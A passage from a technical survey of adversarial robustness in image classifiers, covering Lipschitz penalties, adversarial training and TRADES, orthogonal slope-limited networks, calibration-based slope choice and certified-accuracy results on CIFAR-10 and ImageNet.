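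The penalty was easier to satisfy on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette when the noise had a larger σ. The permitted change in the embedding grows with the distance to the neighbour, but the actual change levels off, just as the sigmoid's slope measured from a data point falls at large distances. The penalty can therefore be low at a large σ even if slopes are steep closer to the data point. Khan and colleagues chose the smallest σ at which the penalty was still clearly active, which was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

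*Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen), an earlier conference version, used L = 1 and tested only FGSM. It reported that GLVQ with the penalty was the most robust combination on all three datasets. The later paper found that limits that high were inactive, which casts doubt on how much the penalty contributed. It also reports that in preliminary experiments with L = 1, the attacked loss mistakenly included the penalty, which made the networks look more robust than they were. It doesn't specify whether this affected the published results.

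### Why random neighbours miss the worst one

In many dimensions, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. A linear function w·x of 784 inputs, where w has length 1, has a steepest slope of 1, but its slope along a random direction is typically about 1/√784, or 0.036. A slope limit of 0.04 would therefore hold for most sampled neighbours, even though the steepest slope is 25 times as large.

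By the same calculation, if an embedding is linear over the range of the noise, its root-mean-square sampled slope is about ‖J‖_F/√d, where d is the number of inputs. With L = 0, the expected sampling penalty per image is σ²‖J‖_F², which is the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues up to a constant. A linear embedding with the average slope measured on MNIST would have a Frobenius norm of about 0.028 · 28 = 0.78. Because the embedding has 16 outputs, its steepest slope would be between 0.2 and 0.78, at least six times the target of 0.032.

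For a nonlinear network, this indirect control can fail because a steep region may extend in only a few directions. Khan and colleagues argue that endless resampling with an unlimited λ would eventually enforce the limit. But in 784 dimensions, the chance that a random direction falls within 60 degrees of a given one is below 10⁻⁴⁰, so practical training can't test every direction. Khan and colleagues accept that the true constant is higher than L, that ε/L is not a certified radius, and that the gains against PGD and Carlini–Wagner are smaller than those against FGSM. They ran each attack with a single random restart and left AutoAttack to future work.

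Other studies confirm that classifiers can tolerate much larger random perturbations than worst-case ones. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 inputs in which the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers and shows that those with only slightly curved decision boundaries are also much more robust to random noise than to worst-case perturbations.

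A classifier can be especially vulnerable to perturbations in just a few directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies seven directions among 784 that account for much of the effect of adversarial perturbations. Removing the part of each perturbation in those directions eliminated about two thirds of its effect, while removing seven random directions made almost no difference. On average, random noise has less than 1% of its squared length in any seven fixed directions. The paper's method therefore penalises the sensitive directions directly, recomputing them at each training step. This takes less computation than adversarial training with three PGD steps, but adversarial training with more steps gives substantially more robustness to large perturbations.

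## Adversarial training and TRADES: the worst case within a fixed radius

Adversarial training replaces random neighbours with the worst ones an attack can find. Each training step first attacks the current network and then updates the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights: the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(x + δ, y)

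Here ℓ is the usual training loss, and r has the same role as the radius in Definition 1. For CIFAR-10, r is usually 8/255 in L∞. The optimization problem fixes r in advance but contains no slope α, so any effect on the slope is indirect.

### Solving the min-max problem

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation. The outer minimisation then takes a gradient step on the loss at the perturbed image, as if it were an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this step if the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is exact. Training a ReLU network with PGD meets neither condition, but the loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

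They also checked whether PGD tends to miss much worse perturbations. For a handful of images, they started it from 100,000 random points in the ball. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, though it doesn't rule out an isolated, much higher maximum. Brau and colleagues note that an approximate search finds only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training minimises that lower bound, so it gives no guarantee about the worst case.

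The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained a small MNIST network against PGD, it predicted the same class for every input, even though it could learn from unperturbed digits.

If training keeps the cross-entropy loss below 0.1 throughout the ball around x, the softmax output of the correct class is at least e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, everywhere in the ball. No output can then change by more than about 0.095 between any two points in the ball. This cap is the same however close the points are, so it does not limit the slope.

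### Separating accuracy from stability

TRADES, a method by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, penalises errors and output changes separately. It starts from the identity

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly but that lie within r of the decision boundary. One of their CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 15.1% of the unperturbed test images and 43.4% of the images after 20 steps of PGD. Its boundary error was therefore at least 28.3%.

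Training minimises

ℓ(F(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of KL(F(x) ‖ F(x′)),

where F is the softmax output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) measures how much two lists of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are equal. Some versions swap its two arguments, as in the formula that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives for TRADES. PGD searches for the worst x′, starting from a slightly displaced copy of x because the gradient of the divergence is zero at x itself.

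The second term doesn't use the label, so TRADES can also train on unlabelled images. If the network gives the same wrong output throughout the ball, only the first term penalises it.

The weight β controls the balance between accuracy on unperturbed images and accuracy under attack. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 91.3% to 87.0%. At β = 5, accuracy was 50.6% under PGD and 81.7% on unperturbed images. With a larger network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.6% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack.

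Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs between 0 and 1 whose label switches every r. A classifier that is always correct has zero robust accuracy, because every input is within r of the other class. A constant classifier has 50% accuracy with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the always-correct classifier as β shrinks and the constant classifier as β grows. The classes touch in this example, but in standard image datasets the closest images of different classes are several times the attack radius apart.

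### From the penalty to a slope limit

Let κ be the largest divergence in the ball around x. Pinsker's inequality states that KL(p ‖ q) is at least ½‖p − q‖₁², with the change measured in the L1 norm. Every x′ in the ball therefore satisfies

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₁ ≤ √(2κ).

If κ = 0.02, the outputs change by at most 0.2 in total. The slope measured from x is then at most 6.4 at the edge of a ball of radius 8/255, but it can be as high as 200 at a distance of 0.001. So the TRADES penalty, like the adversarial loss, caps the change without limiting the slope close to x. The cap keeps the class the same if the largest softmax output exceeds the runner-up by more than √(2κ).

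A slope limit does imply a small penalty. Suppose the scores before softmax, z, have an L2 slope of at most α from x within the ball. The divergence between the outputs at x and x′ equals the error of a linear approximation to the function log(Σ exp(zᵢ)). The gradient of this function is softmax, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the error is at most a quarter of the squared change in the scores:

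KL(F(x) ‖ F(x′)) ≤ α²r²/4.

With α = 10 and r = 8/255, the penalty is at most 0.025. But a small penalty does not guarantee a small slope in the scores, even at the edge of the ball. If two scores change from (10, 0) to (20, 0), the softmax outputs hardly move and the penalty stays near zero. TRADES also averages its penalty over the training images, while α_lim depends on the worst one. Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether training with TRADES produces small slopes.

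### Measuring slopes after training

Yang and colleagues, whose work on distances between classes also includes a comparison of training methods, estimated the slope of each trained network as

the average over test images xᵢ of max over x′ in the ball of ‖F(xᵢ) − F(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖∞.

They searched for the steepest direction with ten gradient steps, as in PGD, but maximised the ratio instead of the loss. Each term estimates the slope from one image, as in Definition 1 with that image as the only point in R. The search can miss the maximum, so each estimate is a lower bound, and the average doesn't show whether some images are unusually steep. F almost certainly means the scores before softmax, because softmax outputs can change by at most 2 in the L1 norm, which is too little to produce the largest slopes they report at distances their search could reach.

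They compared ordinary training with five other methods: a penalty on the loss gradient, local linearity regularisation, adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training. Robust self-training adds the adversarial loss to the ordinary loss, and here it used only labelled images. They tested the methods on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet and a small synthetic problem. The table gives slopes and accuracies under ten-step PGD, at a radius of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet.

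| Training | CIFAR-10 slope | CIFAR-10 under attack | Restricted ImageNet slope | Restricted ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| Local linearity | 94.7 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.6% |
| Robust self-training (weight 2) | 23.8 | 41.8% | 394 | 81.4% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
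| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that more robust methods mostly have lower slopes. In both collections, ordinary training has by far the highest slope and the lowest accuracy under attack, and TRADES with β = 6 has the lowest slope. Adversarial training also lowered the slope on CIFAR-10 to about a sixteenth of its value under ordinary training, although its loss contains no slope term. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

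### Similar slopes, different robustness

In the middle of the table, the slope is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 have nearly the same slope, but TRADES is twice as accurate under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has 2.4 times the slope of the gradient penalty but is almost 18 percentage points more accurate under attack.

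The safe radius also depends on the score gap m, the lead of the winning class. When the L1 norm measures the change in the scores, the gap can shrink by at most α times the distance, so the safe radius is the smaller of r and m/α. On CIFAR-10, the average slope under the gradient penalty allows a total change in the scores of 28.5 · 0.031 = 0.88, so an image with this slope and a gap above 0.88 would be safe. The network classifies 80.7% of unperturbed images correctly but only 21.3% under attack, so many of the correctly classified images must have a smaller gap or a much steeper slope than average.

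The same calculation for Restricted ImageNet gives a change of 10.7 for TRADES and 4.4 for the gradient penalty. TRADES can still be more robust if its score gaps are large enough to offset its steeper slope, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure those gaps, so this explanation is an inference. A few images with very steep slopes could also have raised the average for TRADES, and the L1 norm includes score changes in classes that were never close to being predicted.

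The strength of the attack explains only a small part of the mismatch. Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 22.1% to 14.6% for local linearity regularisation and from 21.3% to 19.2% for the gradient penalty. This made the gradient penalty, which has the lower slope, the more robust of the two. TRADES with β = 1 still had 42.2%, more than twice the gradient penalty's accuracy.

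A low slope can also come with a smaller gap. In the smaller of two MNIST networks, TRADES with β = 6 had a slope of 2.9, compared with 8.8 for adversarial training. But its accuracy under attack was 93.7%, compared with 97.2%, and its accuracy on unperturbed digits was 97.5%, almost two percentage points lower.

### From training images to test images

Adversarial training makes a network much more robust on its training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 93.5% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. For TRADES with β = 6, it was 91.2% and 48.6%. On unperturbed images, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 16 percentage points for adversarial training and 14 for TRADES, compared with six for ordinary training.

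With the gradient penalty, the network never became very robust even on the training images, where its accuracy under attack was only about 25%. Adversarial training does limit the loss in the balls around the training images, but new images lie outside those balls.

To reduce the difference, Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which sets a random share of a network's activations to zero during training. The table gives the results for test images.

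| Training | Slope without dropout | Slope with dropout | Under attack without | Under attack with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 16.5 | 11.7 | 54.2% | 57.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 26.2 | 31.6 | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 48.6% | 52.3% |

Dropout raised TRADES's accuracy under attack and lowered its slope on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it raised the slopes of adversarial training and robust self-training, although Yang and colleagues write at one point that dropout lowers the slope of all methods. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack also shrank from 50 to 44 percentage points, but only because accuracy on the training images fell, so a smaller gap isn't always an improvement.

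### More data and larger networks

Additional training images have helped much more than dropout. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks use TRADES or similar losses with tens or hundreds of millions of images from generative models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the TRADES loss under attack depends on the number of weights N and the number of training images D. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights and fitted the formula

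loss = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E,

where A, B, E, p and q are constants for a given quality of generated images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains. Better generated images lower E, but even perfect ones leave it well above zero, which is the source of the predicted plateau near 90%.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D. With good generated images, the two should grow at about the same rate. The previous record network was too large for its data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same computation, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.7% to 71.6%.

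Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.7%, and gains since then have been small. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 75.0% by training a transformer with TRADES, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The leading model in Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench reached 75.3% with the same architecture as Bartoldson's network.

The training data had a large effect in the transformer experiments. A smaller transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images reached 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. When 90% of its training images were generated, accuracy rose to 73.8%. The weight β mattered far less than in the early TRADES experiments. Raising it from 2 to 6 changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one percentage point and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 95.2% to 93.1%.

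Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the perturbed versions. For 727 of them, at most one of the four gave the original label, and no person gave it confidently. Some of these images no longer showed a clear object, and others appeared to show an object of a different class. If people would have correctly classified every test image that the network got right under attack, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. This estimate is rough because it depends on only three people. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy under attack is 79.5%.

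This result qualifies the argument from distances between classes, because that argument compares only existing photographs, and an attack can create images that are in neither the training set nor the test set. If a perturbation of 8/255 can change which class a person sees in an image, the radius is too large for that image whatever the classifier's slope, because a classifier that keeps its prediction throughout the ball is wrong about some of the images in it.

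### Choosing which examples to perturb

Running PGD on every training image takes a lot of computation, so some methods attack only part of each batch, usually the images with a high loss or a small score gap. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that such measures miss confident examples in steep regions. They prove that for any required gap, loss and slope, some classifier has a point with a larger gap, a smaller loss and a steeper slope.

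The proof uses a linear function with two scores,

F₁(z) = A − n · (z − x₀)·u and F₂(z) = 0,

where u is a direction of length 1. At x₀ the gap is A and the loss is log(1 + e^(−A)), while the slope is n everywhere. One can choose A and n independently, which proves the theorem. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the loss at x₀ is only 0.00005, but the class changes at a distance of A/n = 0.01.

A steep slope alone doesn't make the example fragile, though. With A = 1,000 and the same n, the boundary is at a distance of 1.

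For their selection method, Asante and colleagues create a second version x̃ of each training image x by steps such as flipping, shifting or erasing part of it. They then compute

‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖₂ / (‖x − x̃‖₂ + η),

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is essentially the slope from x to a single other point. The images with the highest values receive PGD perturbations, and the others stay unperturbed. Asante and colleagues prove that the score never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant on a ball that contains x̃. Flipping an image or erasing part of it usually changes some colour values by far more than 8/255, so the theorem rarely applies to the ball that PGD searches.

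The test used CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network and 50 steps of PGD. Attacking the 20% of images with the highest slope scores gave 38.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 32.0% for a random 20% and 31.9% for 20% chosen by score gap. The advantage over random choice is good evidence that the slope score is informative, even though it samples only one point.

The comparison with full adversarial training is less convincing. Asante and colleagues report 36.1% for it, which is low for a network of this size. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, a stronger test, after a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. The selective method took 16 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 19 for full adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the times were 16 and 37 minutes, but both datasets have 50,000 training images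 of the same size, so it is unclear why full training took twice as long there.

Selecting points by slope can also prioritize the wrong ones. In the linear example, a point with A = 1 and n = 100 is 0.01 from the boundary, while one with A = 1,000 and n = 1,000 is 1 away. The slope score gives the second point higher priority, although the first is a hundred times closer to the boundary. Ranking by the gap divided by the slope would order them correctly.

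## Networks with a fixed slope, trained for a larger score gap

Adversarial training fixes the radius and leaves the slope free. One can instead fix the slope in the architecture and train the network for larger score gaps. If the whole network has an L2 slope of at most 1, an image with a score gap of m has a certified radius of m/√2. Parseval networks only encouraged this slope limit, and L2-nonexpansive networks enforced it using a division that can reduce a layer's slope well below 1. Later constructions keep the slope of each linear layer at 1 in every direction, so these layers don't shrink the distances between classes.

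### Orthogonal layers

A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, and multiplying by it preserves every distance. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to turn an unrestricted square matrix θ into an orthogonal one. One of them computes A = θ − θᵀ and then the matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The matrix exp(A) is orthogonal because Aᵀ = −A. If θ has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.5, 3), then A has rows (0, −0.3) and (0.3, 0), and exp(A) has rows (0.955, −0.296) and (0.296, 0.955), which is a rotation by 0.3 radians. The Cayley transform, (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, is also orthogonal and needs a matrix inverse instead of a series.

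Training adjusts θ by ordinary gradient descent, while the layer multiplies its input by exp(A). Brau and colleagues point out that each training step must therefore compute exp(A) and differentiate through it in every layer. Convolutions require further computation. Some methods move them to the frequency domain, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. These methods make each of those matrices orthogonal, but every layer then needs two Fourier transforms, even after training.

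*LipNeXt* does not use θ. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ. This makes exp(Δ) orthogonal, so the weights stay orthogonal after each update. For the smallest updates, the method approximates exp(Δ) by I + Δ + Δ²/2. For a two-dimensional rotation of 0.03 radians, this approximation stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. Ten thousand such updates would stretch them by 0.1%, so after each epoch, or pass through the training data, the method replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

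The network also avoids ordinary convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the image edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Each block therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four different directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

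For the nonlinear step, the network takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Huster and colleagues found that a ReLU network with slope-1 layers can't represent |x|, and this choice avoids that problem. Another common choice is GroupSort, which sorts the activations within small groups. According to Brau and colleagues, GroupSort networks and residual networks with ReLUs can both approximate any single-output function with a slope of at most 1. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with more than two classes.

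### Cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature

A slope limit of 1 makes the certificates valid but doesn't make them large. Certifying an image at radius ε requires a score gap m greater than √2·L·ε, where L is the slope limit. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, this threshold is about 0.2. The hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − m), penalises any smaller gap.

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced in 2018, uses a smoother loss. It subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so the correct class has to lead by ξ just to count as tied. Prach and Lampert later added a temperature τ. Brau and colleagues write the combined loss as

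loss = τ · cross-entropy( softmax( (F(x) − ξ·e_y)/τ ), y ),

where y is the correct class and e_y its one-hot vector. A typical offset is the required gap, ξ = √2·L·ε.

The following example has two classes and L = 1. The last three columns show how much the loss falls per unit increase in the gap. This rate is one minus the softmax value of the correct class.

| Score gap | Certified radius | ξ = 0, τ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.2, τ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.2, τ = 1 |
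|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.35 |

An image with a gap of 0.1 is correctly classified but not certified at 36/255. Without the offset, increasing the gap lowers the loss only slightly, because the image already counts as fairly safe. With the offset, the same small increase lowers the loss almost three times as much. At the higher temperature, the loss also keeps falling as already large gaps grow, so much of the training goes toward images that are already safe and less toward those still misclassified. This fits the report by Brau and colleagues that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce accuracy on unperturbed images.

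Two later losses widen the gap more selectively. EMMA sets a separate offset for each wrong class, so that training enlarges the radius mainly against the runner-up. The logit-annealing loss of BRONet, a network from 2025, puts less weight on images whose gap is already well above the target.

The temperature also determines how restrictive a slope of 1 is, because dividing the scores by τ divides their slope limit by τ. Training with L = 1, τ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.2 is therefore equivalent to training with L = 10, τ = 1 and ξ = 2, apart from a constant factor in the loss. Rescaling a finished network doesn't change its certificates, but changing the scale before training produces a different network.

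### GloRo's extra class

GloRo, the training method of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turns certification into part of the classification task. It adds one more class, meaning "not certified". In the simplified form that Brau and colleagues give, its score is

F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ y of F_j(x) + √2·L·ε,

where y is now the class with the largest ordinary score. The extra class wins exactly when the score gap is too small for a certificate at radius ε.

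Suppose L = 1, ε = 36/255 and the scores are (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). The extra class scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the first class still wins and the network certifies the image. If the second score were 0.7, the extra class would score 0.9 and win.

Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one. No training image has "not certified" as its label, so a high score for that class always increases the loss. GloRo computes an upper bound L on the slope from the current weights instead of fixing the slope at 1. Because L is part of the extra score, training can reduce the loss by widening the gap or by lowering the slope.

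### Choosing the slope by calibration

The equivalence between slope and temperature does not determine which slope limit to use. Chiron and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with limits from 1 to 128 and found that both accuracy and certified accuracy depend strongly on the limit. Their method, LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training), published in July 2026, sets the limit automatically by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

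LiST reserves a tenth of the training images for measuring calibration and repeats three steps:

1. Train for one epoch with the current slope limit L.
2. Find the temperature T for which dividing the scores by T gives the lowest cross-entropy on the reserved images. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident.
3. Replace L by L/T.

With L = 40 and T = 1.25, for example, the next limit is 32. An untrained network is underconfident, so L rises quickly at first, then falls once the network has learned enough to be overconfident. When L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs, which takes about 2,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, LiST freezes L and trains for another 100 epochs on all the images, including the reserved ones.

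On CIFAR-10, starting limits between 0.01 and 10 led to final limits of about 34.7, within 3% of each other. LiST gives each of the 18 layers the same slope, about 1.22, so that the slopes multiply to the overall limit. The final limit can't be calculated from a network trained at L = 1, because a network trained under such a strict limit learns a different and less accurate function. Calibrating that network afterwards requires multiplying its scores by only about 1.85.

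The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The attack is AutoAttack at an L2 radius of 0.5, and the certificates are for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Training | Unperturbed | Calibration error | Under attack, 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
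| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% | 63.1% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 7.7% | 61.9% | – |

With the slope limit fixed at L = 128, a certificate requires a score gap of 25.6. Without an offset, cross-entropy levels off long before the gap reaches that size, and almost no image qualifies. The network is more robust than the certificates suggest, since 32.8% of the images withstood an attack at a radius 3.5 times as large. At L = 1, a gap of 0.2 is enough, but the network misclassifies more than a third of the images. Of the fixed limits in the table, L = 4 gives the highest certified accuracy.

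LiST mainly improves calibration. With an offset of 0, it reaches almost the same accuracy as training with a fixed limit of L = 32, and with an offset of 3, its accuracy and robustness are close to those at L = 4. Its calibration error is lower in both comparisons, and the difference is larger in the second (1.2% against 13.5%). Chiron and colleagues call the calibrated limit a principled balance between accuracy and robustness, but acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily maximise certified accuracy. With an offset of 0, LiST certifies little more than half as many images as training with L = 4, so the user still has to choose the offset by hand.

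The certified accuracy at offset 0 is also uncertain. The 34.5% figure is an average over three runs, but another table in the paper gives 25.8% for apparently the same setting, with no explanation for the difference. In that second table, LiST reached 57.3% accuracy and 10.4% certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-100, and 42.8% and 12.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Calibration errors were about 2% or less on both datasets.

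Chiron and colleagues also repeated the training with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 50,000. This lowered the final slope limit from 34.7 to 15.7 and accuracy from 86.9% to 77.4%, but raised certified accuracy from 25.8% to 37.6%. Prach and Lampert, by contrast, found that extra data raised certified accuracy at a fixed slope. With LiST, extra data makes the network accurate enough to justify higher confidence, which raises the slope limit and therefore the score gap needed for a certificate.

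Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under attack in the table but provides no certificate. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is close to that of LiST without an offset.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In January 2026, *LipNeXt* reported higher certified accuracy than earlier slope-1 networks at nearly every radius it tested. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of BRONet and AOL, an earlier network by Prach and Lampert with almost orthogonal layers. All radii are in L2. Some of the networks trained on extra images from a generative model.

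| Network | Generated images | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| *LipNeXt*, 256 million weights | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| *LipNeXt*, 512 million weights | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest network has more than seven times as many weights as BRONet. With generated images, it improves on BRONet by 5.5 percentage points on unperturbed images, but by only 3.4 at 36/255 and 1.3 at 108/255, so most of the gain is on images with small certified radii. AOL, by contrast, is the least accurate on unperturbed images among the networks trained without generated images, but certifies the most at 108/255. Even that radius, about 0.42, is below the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for L2 attacks.

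On ImageNet, a network with two billion weights reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and classified 57.0% of unperturbed images correctly. BRONet's certified accuracy had been 37.6%, or 40.7% with generated images. For a radius of 1, *LipNeXt* trained a separate network of the same size, which reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier slope-limited network in the comparison. Training for the larger radius lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 16 percentage points, to 41.0%. In both cases, the largest radius used in training was 1.5 times the one used in testing.

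Certified accuracy was still rising with network size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain.

A radius of 1 is a common standard for randomized smoothing, which fixes a slope without restricting the network. This method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and predicts the class that wins most often. Brau and colleagues explain how it fits the same scheme. Let p be the probability that a given class wins under the noise, and let Ψ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. As a function of the input, Ψ⁻¹(p) has a slope of at most 1/σ, whatever the network. If the top two classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

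(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. However, the probabilities must be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability and takes thousands of forward passes per image, compared with one for a slope-1 network.

### Tighter global bounds and local bounds

Orthogonal layers make the product of the layers' slopes a good estimate of the network's real slope. Another approach keeps ordinary layers and computes a better bound. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, add a term to the loss that falls as the certified radius of a correctly classified image grows. The radius is the smallest value of

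(F_y(x) − F_i(x)) / L_yi

over all other classes i, where L_yi is a global bound on the slope of the difference between the two scores. The loss therefore rewards both a larger gap and a smaller slope, but only for differences that affect the prediction.

To compute L_yi, they use the fact that a ReLU never falls as its input rises. Its slope lies between 0 and 1, so it equals x/2 plus a remainder with a slope between −1/2 and 1/2. For a network W₁ReLU(W₀x), this gives the bound

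½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖,

which is never larger than the usual product ‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖. Suppose W₀ stretches the first input by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, while W₁ does the reverse. The usual product is 16, but W₁W₀ stretches both inputs by 4, so the new bound is 2 + 8 = 10. The true slope is 4.

For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the usual product gave an average bound of 139.8 on the slope of the difference between two scores. The new method reduced this to 23.4 when applied to the whole network and to 11.3 when applied to each pair of classes separately. For the same score gaps, the pairwise bound therefore gives a certified radius about 12 times as large as the usual product does.

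These bounds still hold for all inputs, whereas *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* computes a bound for the neighbourhood of each training image. Like the method of Muthukumar and Sulam, it leaves out units whose output stays constant there. An ordinary ReLU is constant only for negative inputs, so the paper also caps its output at a learned threshold. With a threshold of 2, a unit whose input stays between 2.5 and 4 always outputs 2, so it can be left out too. An extra loss term encourages more units to be constant.

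Fazlyab and colleagues compared their results with published ones for GloRo and for local bounds, using networks of similar size. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on unperturbed images in brackets.

| Training | MNIST, radius 1.58 | CIFAR-10, radius 36/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 50.1% (92.9%) | 58.4% (77.0%) | 22.4% (35.5%) |
| Local bounds, best version | 55.8% (96.3%) | 60.7% (77.4%) | 23.4% (36.9%) |
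| Fazlyab and colleagues | 63.4% (96.3%) | 64.2% (74.8%) | 18.0% (24.0%) |

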